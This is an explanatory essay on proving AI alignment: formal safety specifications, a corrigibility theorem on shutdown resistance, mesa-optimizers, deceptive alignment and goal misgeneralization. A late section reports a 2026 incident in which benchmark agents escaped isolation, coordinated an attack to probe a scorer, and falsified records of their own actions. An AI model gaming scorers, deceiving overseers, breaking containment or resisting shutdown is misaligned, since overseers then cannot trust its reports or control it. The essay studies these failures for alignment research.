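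People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a highly accurate and interpretable model of human behaviour would itself be artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to specify a range of possible behaviours and verify the system against all of them, as in the tank example. This works when a crude range is enough. But a range wide enough to include every possible response to a chatbot would include someone who attacks a neighbour after reading a soup recipe, so no reply would pass verification. Excluding such responses makes the proof possible but brings back an assumption about how people behave.

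Physics alone would not be enough either, because a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physical laws. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists sound abstractions of physical laws as a research goal, but says they remain hard to construct.

### Defining harm

Specifying "not harmful" can be nearly as hard as specifying "good". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is vague, with disputed borderline cases, and that whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A developer could instead require that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. A measurable substitute for harm, like other proxies, could become less accurate when a system is optimised against it.

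Their most useful reply is that many applications do not need a general definition. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can define a collision, so they can write a safety specification for the whole car without writing one for its vision system. Developers can also use a condition that is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. Another of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These specifications avoid disputes about harm by covering cases where people largely agree. They help much less with a general assistant, whose users may ask for anything.

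### Safe but useless systems

A system that does nothing satisfies many safety specifications. Ammann mentions specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, and such a system meets any limit of this kind.

However, developers do not always have to prove that a system is useful. Users notice when a pump controller wastes electricity, and engineers can improve the controller by ordinary training while the program that checks its outputs keeps the water level safe. Some specifications can also include performance. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a full set of driving rules for expected conditions and a smaller set of safety rules that a backup system maintains in other conditions.

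The objection is stronger when a specification has to be very conservative. If the only systems that pass are much less capable than unverified ones, developers will be tempted to use the unverified ones.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding this kind of work with £59 million, according to the web page for its *Safeguarded AI* programme. David Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

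The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had cancelled the search for a team to develop specialised machine learning because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to the programme's mathematical tools. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on controlling physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

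The programme is now building an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents could use to write models, specifications and proofs. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A funding call that closed in July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components or test them by attacking them. The programme is due to end in late 2027. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA has launched a related programme called CLARA. Daigle (2026) reports in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that CLARA aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning so that proofs can support the results.

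ARIA's change of direction makes the work more practical but less directly relevant to alignment. The gatekeeper was supposed to restrict what an AI system does, whereas a proof about a firewall applies to a program that an AI system has written. The firewall can be secure even if the system that wrote it is misaligned, but the proof doesn't limit what that system does elsewhere.

Dalrymple argues that feedback from a proof checker is much harder for a model to exploit than feedback from tests. But a model can still exploit a weak specification, as the empty-list program that Lean accepted shows. Ammann recognises this problem. As AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust in the results depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to audit these with particular care.

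### Keeping human values out of the specification

Experience with verifying large systems suggests another reason to specify less. A longer specification has more places for mistakes, and its requirements can interact. Ten requirements form 45 pairs that a proof may have to consider, and 100 form 4,950. From an engineer's point of view, human values are a poor choice for the central part of a specification because they are complicated and nobody designed them to be easy to understand.

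Engineers have dealt with a similar problem in programming languages. A theorem about a program written in C normally depends on a formal definition of C, which is long and easy to get wrong. But if engineers also verify the compiler that translates the program into machine instructions, they can prove a theorem about the instructions. The definition of C then appears only inside the proof, where a mistake either makes the proof fail or does not affect the final theorem. An AI system might likewise contain detailed models of people that help it achieve some simpler goal, even though its top-level specification does not refer to people.

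A related philosophical argument is that it is not obvious why a specification should take its values from individual people. Life is organised in layers, with cells inside organisms and organisms inside societies, and what is good for one layer may be bad for another. Someone who uses "alignment" to mean serving the people responsible for a system has already chosen the layer of individual people, although they may still have moral reasons to consider other layers.

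The engineering argument is a good reason to start with firewalls and water tanks, but it is weaker when extended to alignment. Engineers can leave C out of the final theorem because C is only a means to something they can describe without it, such as which network traffic a device lets through. In alignment, what people want is itself the goal. A specification that never mentioned people would need some other condition that reliably led to results they accept, and finding one may be no easier than describing their values.

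### Corrigibility as a specification

*Corrigibility* means that a system accepts correction and shutdown. It is an attractive target because it is simpler than human values, yet it could apply to a general agent, and people could correct mistakes in the agent's other goals later. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adopts five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent:

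- shuts down when asked
- does not try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button
- does not try to cause its own shutdown
- ensures that any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursues its normal goal

An agent that simply maximises reward will often violate these criteria. If it gets no reward after shutdown but expects a reward of 5 from continuing, it gains by disabling the shutdown button. If the designers raise the reward for shutdown to 6, it gains by getting someone to press the button. Researchers have tried to make the agent indifferent between shutting down and continuing, but indifference alone does not make the agent honest or its successors corrigible.

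In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) constructed a safety layer that adds corrigibility to a utility-maximising agent, and proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, outside forces may be strong enough to break the layer. Nayebi instead gives the agent several separate objectives and makes the safety objectives outweigh the task.

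### Nayebi's theorem

The basic version is a game with one round. The assistant and a human each see part of the situation, and the assistant may send a message. It can act at once, which disables the off switch, wait for the human to approve or refuse, or switch itself off. Its total utility is

> *U* = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + α₃*U*₃ + α₄*U*₄ + α₅*U*₅,

where the weights are positive and each is smaller than the one before. The terms are:

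| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| *U*₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| *U*₂, access to the switch | 0 if the assistant's estimate of whether the switch works stays the same, lower if it changes |
| *U*₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| *U*₄, low impact | 0 if the expected values of a chosen set of side goals stay the same, down to −1 as they change |
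| *U*₅, the task | between −*B* and *B* |

The theorem also requires gaps between the weights. If *c* is the size of the smallest possible impact penalty above zero, the conditions are

> α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅,
>
> α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅,
>
> α₄ > (2*B*/*c*)α₅.

With *B* = 1 and *c* = 0.5, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy them. An assistant that waits gets at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if it lies, has the largest impact and does its task as badly as possible. One that acts at once gets at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3, so waiting is always better. By similar comparisons, an assistant that waits does best to tell the truth, and then to choose a true message with no impact penalty. By the theorem, every optimal policy therefore waits, tells the truth and incurs no impact penalty, and it performs the task as well as it can within those limits. The criterion about created agents does not apply in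 a single round.

This proves that, in the game, the other four criteria are compatible and an explicit utility function can produce them. The proof is simple because the definitions already assume much of what it needs. Under the rules of the game, waiting never disables the switch, and the argument about impact assumes that a true message without a penalty is available. The assistant may also choose the permitted message most likely to win approval. A true but one-sided description of a bad plan could therefore pass unless the side goals in *U*₄ happen to penalise it.

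Corrigibility does not guarantee good results. If acting is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible assistant will wait for permission and then do harm. Nayebi proves that the expected task utility is not negative if the human refuses whenever acting looks worse than shutdown, and if shutdown is not harmful on average.

### Errors, repeated rounds and undecidability

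A real system would have to learn these terms and would not optimise them perfectly. For one round, Nayebi proves that the probability of acting without approval, lying or incurring an impact penalty is at most

> *C*(ε₂ + 4ε₁),

where ε₁ is the largest error in the learned utility, ε₂ is how far the policy falls short of the best one, and *C* depends on the weights. For the weights above, *C* is 3.2, so if both errors are 0.01, the limit is 16%.

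The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a bound on the largest error over all possible histories, which is a much stronger assumption. A low average error on test data does not establish this bound, because the error could be large in situations the tests did not include.

As stated, the extension to several rounds applies only when future rewards are heavily discounted. Its proof requires the immediate benefit of safe behaviour to outweigh the largest possible change in all later rewards. Nayebi acknowledges that increasing the weight on deference cannot achieve this when the discount factor γ is ½ or more, and suggests limiting the size of rewards instead. The stated conditions are stricter and require γ to be below 1/9, because one of the safety margins is always smaller than α₄ but must exceed a threshold larger than 8α₄γ/(1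 − γ). Reinforcement learning often uses values of γ near 0.99.

The upper bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. If γ is 0.05, this factor is about 540 billion after ten rounds, so the bound is useful only if the errors are tiny. A sharper proof might give a smaller bound, since the safety terms concern one step at a time. The extension also does not prove that an agent would choose to create corrigible successors, because it assumes that every successor inherits the same five terms.

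An attacker could change those terms, so someone may need to check whether an altered agent is still corrigible. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Given any program *P*, one can build an agent that stays idle while *P* runs and violates corrigibility once if *P* stops. A perfect checker could then determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This rules out a universal checker, but not a proof about a particular agent designed to be easy to verify.

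Nayebi argues that a randomised procedure can efficiently check an agent over a limited number of steps, comparable to the thousands of tokens in current adversarial tests. But an agent could pass such a check and misbehave one step after it ends, and a procedure that samples a limited number of runs can miss a rare violation.

### From a narrow property to alignment

If every aligned system must have some property, proving that a system has it rules out one way of being misaligned. The proof establishes alignment only if the property is also sufficient for alignment. Neither a safe water level nor corrigibility is sufficient, because a pump controller that keeps the water at a safe level may still waste the town's electricity, and a corrigible agent may still have the wrong task.

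The two kinds of proof also differ in what they assume about the trained network. The program that checks the pump's commands keeps the water level safe whatever objective the network pursues, as long as the world model is right and nothing bypasses the check. The corrigibility theorem covers a far wider range of behaviour, but it assumes that the agent already maximises the specified utility, or nearly does. It does not address whether training would produce such an agent, which is a question about inner alignment.

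## What outer and inner alignment mean, and whether the split holds

Training selects a network by its behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named one resulting difficulty the inner alignment problem and distinguished it from the outer alignment problem. Other researchers have since broadened both terms, and some reject the split. The dispute matters for proofs because a theorem that assumes outer alignment to establish inner alignment needs an exact boundary between them.

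### The original definitions

The 2019 definitions start from an *optimizer*, a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers were also produced by a search but do not search themselves.

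Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the *base optimizer* because it selects models by the base objective. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that is itself an optimizer ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta"). Its *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses to select its own outputs.

A network with no built-in search might learn to play chess by comparing possible continuations. The mesa-optimizer is then the whole network, not an agent inside it. Programmers choose the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training happens to find. Outer alignment is the match between the intended goal and the base objective, and inner alignment, in this original sense, is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

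Two formulas summarise how the objectives are related. Let θ be the network's parameters, *B* the base objective and *M* the mesa-objective. "Arg max" means the choice that gives the highest value.

> Selected parameters: θ* = arg max over θ of E[*B*(π(θ))]
>
> Resulting policy: π(θ) = arg max over π of E[*M*(π | θ)]

The lower formula assumes that the network follows the best policy for its mesa-objective. The upper formula describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy has the highest expected score on the base objective. *M* does not appear in the upper formula, so training never scores the mesa-objective. Two networks with different mesa-objectives get the same score if they behave the same way in training.

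This can happen even when the training data contain enough information to tell the objectives apart. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that the reward depends only on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But a network with the objective of pressing the button and a network with the objective of turning on the lamp will both press the button as often as they can, so training cannot select between them.

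Whether training produces mesa-optimizers at all is a separate question. Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model in which an environment contains *N* kinds of situation, each requiring its own policy. Training has a total effort *P* to spend, measured by how many times it can halve the set of candidate policies. Spending *f*(*x*) of this on a search procedure lets the network apply *x* units of effort to any situation it meets. Training divides what is left among all *N* situations, so each one receives

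> (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* = 1,000 units are divided between ready-made habits and search, and putting *x* units into search gives each of *N* kinds of situation *f*(*x*) = *x*/10 units. Putting nothing into search gives each kind 1,000/*N* units, and putting everything into it gives each 100. Search is therefore better only when there are more than ten kinds of situation. This suggests that varied tasks favour mesa-optimizers, but nobody knows *f* for a real network.

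### Proxies and deception

A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective both on the training data and in new situations, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree only on the training data. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things both score 1 in every training maze. If later mazes have blue doors and red chairs, the door-seeker still reaches the door, while the red-seeker goes just as competently to a chair. If one training maze in a hundred had contained a blue door and a red chair, the red-seeker would have averaged 0.99, and a thorough enough search would have rejected it.

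The red-seeker is an example of *proxy alignment*, in which a model pursues something that accompanied the base objective in training. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a cleaning robot whose objective is to sweep as many dusty floors as possible. It cleans well until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep the floor again. Another robot's objective is to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it later discovers that it can do this by vacuuming the soil in a potted plant.

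A model can also behave well because it is mistaken. A robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence will clean a room if it wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. Once it learns that the dirt still exists, it no longer has a reason to clean, so correcting its belief makes its behaviour worse.

There are informal reasons to expect proxies. Working out how each action serves a distant objective takes a lot of computation, which a proxy can save. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to reason that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much slower than responding to pain. Also, more objectives match the base objective in training than match it everywhere, so some of those that match only in training are probably simpler. These arguments make pseudo-alignment plausible but don't establish how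 common it is, and the paper acknowledges that no complete theory exists.

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model understands the base objective but scores well on it only as a means to some other end. For instance, it might expect training to change its objective if it scores poorly. Once it concludes that training is over, it no longer has that reason to cooperate.

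More varied training mazes would expose the model that seeks red things instead of doors, because some of the mazes would separate redness from doors. They might not expose a deceptive model, which could recognise the new mazes as training and go to the door. A deceptive model changes its behaviour only in situations it takes to be outside training, which are difficult for developers to include in training.

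"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) did not claim that the systems of its time contained dangerous mesa-optimizers. It noted that this would be hard to check because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

### The broader definition

Many people now call a network "inner aligned" if it pursues the base objective outside the training data, whether or not it performs search. MIT's *Week 3*, a course page on inner alignment, covers whether a model's actual goals match its training objective, and lists goal misgeneralization alongside mesa-optimization and deception.

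Hubinger preferred a separate name for the broad notion. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), he kept "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and divided the larger problem into three conditions:

- *Outer alignment*: every model that performs optimally on the base objective, given perfect training and unlimited data, has acceptable aims.
- *Objective robustness*: the objective that best describes the model's behaviour is acceptably close to the base objective.
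- *Capability robustness*: the model pursues that objective competently in new situations.

A model with outer alignment and objective robustness has acceptable aims. If it also has capability robustness, its actions are acceptable too. For a mesa-optimizer, inner alignment is a way to achieve objective robustness, but a model that does not search can have objective robustness without being inner aligned. Hubinger therefore does not treat outer and inner alignment as complements, and a system that has both may still do harm through incompetence.

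The weak point is the objective that "best describes" a model's behaviour, which Hubinger defines as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that any reward function fits any behaviour unless the observer makes assumptions about the agent's rationality. Even a bottle cap perfectly maximises the objective of doing exactly what it does, and if such objectives counted, nothing could fail for lack of competence.

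A reviewer of *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* raised the case of an AI researcher who unknowingly builds a dangerous system. The researcher means well and may be highly skilled, so it is unclear which condition has failed. To use this scheme in a proof, one would first have to state how an objective follows from behaviour.

### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known experiment shows how hard it can be to tell whether a failure is one of outer or inner alignment. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they did not see in training. The agent starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so experimenters can have as many as they want.

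Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The researchers counted a run as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as *goal misgeneralization* if it missed the coin and reached the end. In the second case, the agent could still get through levels but used that skill for the wrong purpose.

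*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In testing, the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. An agent can run into the coin by accident on its way to the end, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have gained the other 3.63 percentage points just by avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

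Langosco and colleagues used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that ignored coins would collect one. Their trained agents misgeneralized less often than such an agent would, so the visible coin probably had some influence on them.

One explanation is that the coin was always at the end of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and also varied the coin's position during training. When coins appeared anywhere in the last 20% of a level during training, the agent could find coins anywhere in the test levels. More varied training data fixed the behaviour without any change to the reward.

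The other explanation is that the reward was correct from the start and the agent learned the wrong goal. In the test levels, the reward would have given nothing to an agent that missed the coin. Even the improved training levels did not rule out every wrong goal. An agent that looked for coins only in the last fifth of a level would have done equally well in training, but the network happened to learn something more general.

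Changing the learning method can also help. The 2023 paper tested an agent that trained on the original levels and then kept learning in the test levels, without reward information there. This agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. The failure therefore depends on both the data and how the network learns from them.

The CoinRun agent's behaviour is a clear inner alignment failure in the broad sense. In the 2019 sense, it counts only if the network chooses actions by searching for ones that do well on an internal objective. The experiment does not show such a search, and a few habits, such as running right and jumping over obstacles, could produce the same behaviour.

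### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises the same question about far more capable systems. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks with an automated scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what the agents were trying to achieve.

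Errors in the benchmark had made many of the agents' tasks impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate and began looking for ways to pass anyway. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

The agents could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained each answer by the intended method. METR believes OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the answers alone would have been enough.

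The scorer was flawed, because it would have accepted an answer from an agent that had not done the task. If similar scorers had been used to train the agents, the failure would be at least partly a failure of outer alignment, because training would have rewarded cheating that OpenAI did not want.

But this scorer was part of an evaluation, and the agents' willingness to cheat probably came from earlier training. The base objective was at fault if that training rewarded successful cheating, whereas the learned goal was at fault if training consistently penalised cheating and the agents still cheated when given impossible tasks. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents from training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement learning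 runs had reinforced the misbehaviour.

The agents mistakenly believed the scorer was stricter than it was, and responded by looking for ways to deceive it. Some worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. Adding the missing check would therefore probably not have removed their motive for cheating. This suggests they had learned to seek a passing score even when they knew it was not what the task's designers intended.

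Whether that goal differs from the base objective depends on how one defines the base objective. If it is the number the scorer records, an agent that tampers with the scorer is pursuing the base objective, and the failure is one of outer alignment. If it is the score an untampered scorer would give, tampering does not raise it, and an agent that tampers has learned a different goal. A formal definition of inner alignment would have to specify which of these is the base objective.

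Describing each agent as maximising its own score is also too simple. Some ran experiments that gave the group information but risked failing their own tasks, although some of these agents already expected disqualification and had little to lose. A discussion of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, cites an agent that declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The transcripts are an imperfect guide to motives because METR had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of them.

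### Wentworth's argument

The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, argues that most apparent inner failures are really outer ones. His proof is short:

1. Call a training setup outer aligned if every policy with the highest possible expected reward in training is aligned.
2. Suppose training produces a misaligned policy.
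3. If that policy has the highest possible expected reward in training, the setup was not outer aligned.
4. If it does not, training failed to find an optimal policy.
5. So if the setup was outer aligned, misalignment can come only from imperfect optimisation.

In CoinRun, running to the end earned the full reward on the training levels, so by this argument the failure is one of outer alignment. The same is true of a deceptive model that scores perfectly in training.

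Wentworth illustrates the distinction with evolution, treating reproductive success as the base objective. Before contraception existed, wanting it did not reduce anyone's number of descendants. The desire for it today is therefore an outer failure, because success in the ancestral environment was a poor guide to success in the modern one. A true inner failure exploits a weakness in the search itself. For example, some gene variants bias inheritance in their own favour and can persist even though they slightly reduce the organism's reproduction.

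An early objection was that this makes almost every failure an outer alignment failure. Training never reproduces the world exactly, so dangerous behaviour that appears only after deployment would always count as a failure of the training setup. Wentworth accepted that outer alignment, as he used the term, includes ensuring that training generalises. He denied that the training and deployment environments must therefore be identical, since a learning method can be robust to the changes that matter.

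Hubinger replied that he had never meant to restrict outer alignment to the training data. His definition concerns policies that are optimal in every situation that could arise. An agent that ignores the coin is not optimal in that sense, because it loses reward when the coin moves. The CoinRun reward can then be outer aligned while the agent fails, and deception is never an outer alignment failure. Much of the disagreement thus comes from which situations the expected reward averages over:

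| What outer alignment covers | What went wrong in CoinRun |
|---|---|
| The reward's consequences in every possible situation | The agent did not learn to pursue the reward outside training |
| The reward's consequences in the training levels | The levels and the reward allowed a wrong policy to score perfectly |

After this exchange, Wentworth restated his conclusion with generalisation as a separate condition:

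> outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation ⇒ alignment

This version is compatible with Hubinger's definitions. It also implies that mesa-optimizers are a distinct problem only if they exploit imperfections in training, because generalisation errors need attention whether or not a network performs search.

Whether it is enough to assume outer alignment and prove inner alignment can depend on which situations the definitions cover. A commenter on Wentworth's post considered a reward that mistakenly gives +100 for stepping into lava, in a game whose training levels contain no lava. If outer alignment covers only the training levels, this reward is outer aligned. If inner alignment requires only that the agent pursue the reward, an agent that walks into lava whenever it can is inner aligned, even though it destroys itself. At least one of the definitions therefore has to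 cover the situations that will arise after training and compare the results with what people want.

### Dr Nefarious

Wentworth made a more general argument in the discussion of Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), which proposed to study inner alignment mathematically. He claimed that an objective is not well defined without the data and any prior that go with it. Suppose developers train a network to label images as true or false examples of something. They could swap the two labels in either the objective function or the dataset, and the trained network would be the same. Swapping them in the function is clearly an outer alignment error, so Wentworth concluded that swapping them in the data must be one too.

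The same holds for a system that maximises the expected value of some quantity *X*, because the data and prior determine what *X* refers to. On this view, the objective, data and prior together specify what the developers want.

His main example is an agent called Dr Nefarious, who wants to influence other people through their predictions of him. If someone asks an AI model what Dr Nefarious will do and the model predicts correctly, he controls part of its answer. For example, he might decide to write a harmful computer program because he expects someone to ask what he will write, and an accurate prediction would then reproduce the program. If the model predicts incorrectly, its answer is useless.

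Wentworth argues that this is an outer alignment problem, even though a hostile agent inside the model's predictions is manipulating its output, which looks like an inner alignment failure. The developers have not yet worked out what they want the model to do instead, since an accurate prediction is dangerous and an inaccurate one is no help. If they could express what they wanted through the objective, data and prior, the only remaining source of failure would be an imperfect search that something could manipulate.

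Demski answered that a problem can be both inner and outer if inner misalignment means that a system's internal objective differs from the base objective, and outer misalignment means that the base objective fails to meet people's needs. Wentworth agreed in principle but still thought the outer part came first, because developers have to decide what they want from the predictor in any case, and removing only the hostile agent would leave the objective wrong.

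Demski also questioned whether machine learning has a complete objective to optimise. Developers want a model to do well on deployment data that do not exist yet, so they cannot calculate how well it will do. Instead, they score it on training data, often with a penalty for complexity. They may also stop training early, because improving the training score further can worsen results on new data. If that score fully expressed what they wanted, they would have no reason to stop early. Imperfections in the search therefore act partly as a prior, which makes it hard to separate a wrong objective from an imperfect search.

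This is consistent with Wentworth's proof, which concerns what follows if training fully optimises an aligned objective. But it limits how much we can learn from the proof about actual training, where full optimisation is impossible and not always desirable. Another participant in the discussion objected that choosing an objective, data and prior with only good optima would be about as hard as specifying the desired result exactly.

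By the end, Demski was largely persuaded that it could be useful to separate the part of a system that specifies its aim from the part that handles uncertainty. But he doubted that solving outer alignment, in the intuitive sense of choosing the right aim, would also remove hostile agents from a prior. Priors are usually judged by their average accuracy, but a hypothesis containing a hostile agent can be accurate almost all the time and make one catastrophic error when that benefits the agent. He thought this problem needed its own solution, whatever it was called.

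### Turner's critique

Alex Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, rejects the split for a different reason. He thinks it replaces one hard problem with two harder ones, neither of which people need to solve. Outer alignment requires a reward function that remains a good guide even when a very capable system tries to maximise it, and inner alignment requires a system that cares only about that reward function.

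His argument begins with the difference between wanting something and wanting a high evaluation. Suppose developers want an AI system to make diamonds. A system that seeks high scores from a diamond evaluator has a reason to look for plans that the evaluator overrates, while a system that wants diamonds does not, because those plans only appear to produce diamonds. Successful inner alignment to an imperfect evaluator would therefore create a system that searches for the evaluator's errors, which is what makes outer alignment so difficult.

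Turner suggests thinking of a loss function as a chisel. In training, a reward tends to strengthen the computations that led to the rewarded behaviour. The reward does not have to describe the resulting goal, just as a chisel does not have to resemble the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws, though that is not the aim.

In one of Turner's examples, a trainer watches an AI system through one-way glass and rewards it for reaching a gold coin. The system could fool the trainer by putting a convincing video screen in front of the glass. But if training has made it want gold coins, it has no reason to do so. The reward process does not fully capture the intended goal, and the system does not pursue reward, yet it does what the trainer wants. So even if outer and inner alignment together are sufficient for alignment, they are not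 necessary.

Turner also appeals to human development. The brain has circuits that reinforce behaviour, but people do not simply try to activate them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that those circuits helped to form, not trying to maximise their output. Under the inner/outer distinction, human values are inner alignment failures. This is modest evidence, as Turner acknowledges, that useful values can arise without inner alignment. But people judge the outcome by their own values, so it is not surprising that they think the process that formed those values worked.

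One reply to Turner is that his view may leave developers with less control. If a reward does not determine the goal a network learns, a good reward does not guarantee a good goal. He agrees that the central difficulty is predicting how training signals shape what a network comes to value, and he doesn't claim to have a theory that does this.

The accuracy of the reward still matters. A trainer who often mistakes cubic zirconia for diamonds may produce a system that values both. Turner's argument at most relaxes the requirement, so that the reward has to be good enough in the situations that shape the system, but not in every situation a superintelligence could create.

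Giving up the base objective as the standard also makes alignment harder to prove. A reward function is a formal object, at least when a program computes it, so one can try to prove that a system's behaviour fits it. Without that standard, one would have to prove that the behaviour fits the intended goal, which someone would first have to define formally.

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* suggests a more limited use for the split, defining outer and inner alignment as the two parts of a particular kind of safety proposal rather than as a way to classify failures. The outer part is a process for providing rewards that would lead to good enough outcomes if the actual AI system maximised them as well as it could. The inner part is a process for ensuring that the system robustly tries to maximise those rewards, including in new circumstances.

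This answers some of Turner's criticism, because the reward only has to withstand the abilities of one particular system. A reward that a superintelligence could exploit may be good enough for a system that cannot find the exploit. This also makes each part a claim that developers have to support before deployment. The designers of a CoinRun agent could easily defend the outer part, since the agent cannot tamper with the reward for collecting a coin. For the inner part, they would have to show that the agent will go for the coin in untested levels.

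## Proving inner alignment relative to an assumed objective

The designers of a CoinRun agent could try to show that it will go for the coin in untested levels by proving a theorem about how they trained it. They could take the reward as given in the theorem and argue separately about whether it is the right reward.

### The theorem one would want

Let *R* be the base objective, and let *R*(π, *e*) be the value of a policy π under *R* in an environment *e*. For a class *E* of environments, the theorem would read:

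> With probability at least 1 − η, training returns a policy *t* such that, for every environment *e* in *E*, *R*(*t*, *e*) ≥ *R*ₘₐₓ(*e*) − δ.

Here *R*ₘₐₓ(*e*) is the best value any policy achieves in *e*, δ is the permitted shortfall, and η allows for bad luck in the training data or the network's random starting values. For CoinRun, *E* might contain every level the program can generate, with the coin in any reachable place. An agent that always runs to the end would fail this test in any level where it misses the coin.

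The theorem would establish more than inner alignment in the broad sense, because it would also rule out an agent that pursued the coin but kept falling into lava. It would not require a definition of a mesa-objective, since it concerns only behaviour. A network that chose its actions by searching with some other objective would still pass if those actions were nearly optimal under *R* throughout the class.

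The class cannot contain every environment. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons once. In one environment only the left button gives a reward of 1, and in another only the right one does. Nothing the agent observes beforehand tells it which environment it is in. If it presses the left button with probability *p*, its value is *p* in the first environment and 1 − *p* in the second, so it falls short of the best value by at least ½ in at least one of them. No training method can guarantee a smaller shortfall on a class that contains both. Whoever states the theorem has to exclude such pairs and then argue that the real world is like the environments that remain.

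### From the base objective to the intended goal

Suppose the intended goal can also be written as a reward, *U*, and that the values of every policy under *R* and *U* differ by at most ε. Fix one environment in the class, and let *b* be the best policy under *U*. Then:

1. *U*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*t*) − ε, because the two values of *t* differ by at most ε.
2. *R*(*t*) ≥ *R*ₘₐₓ − δ, by the theorem.
3. *R*ₘₐₓ ≥ *R*(*b*), because no policy does better under *R* than the best one.
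4. *R*(*b*) ≥ *U*(*b*) − ε, because the two values of *b* differ by at most ε.

Together these give

> *U*(*t*) ≥ *U*(*b*) − (2ε + δ).

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.01, the trained policy scores within 0.05 of the best policy on the intended goal. The loss reaches 0.05 when *b* is worth 0.90 under *U* and 0.88 under *R*, while *t* is worth 0.85 under *U* and 0.87 under *R*. These values satisfy every assumption.

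This is a *conditional guarantee*, a theorem that the system does well by an objective which people assume, but have not proved, to be the right one. Only the second step requires a proof about training, and that proof never mentions *U*. In this sense, someone could prove inner alignment while only assuming outer alignment. Whether the result is useful depends on ε, as three policies can show:

| Policy | Value under *U* | Value under *R* |
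|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.62 |
| C | 0 | 0.95 |

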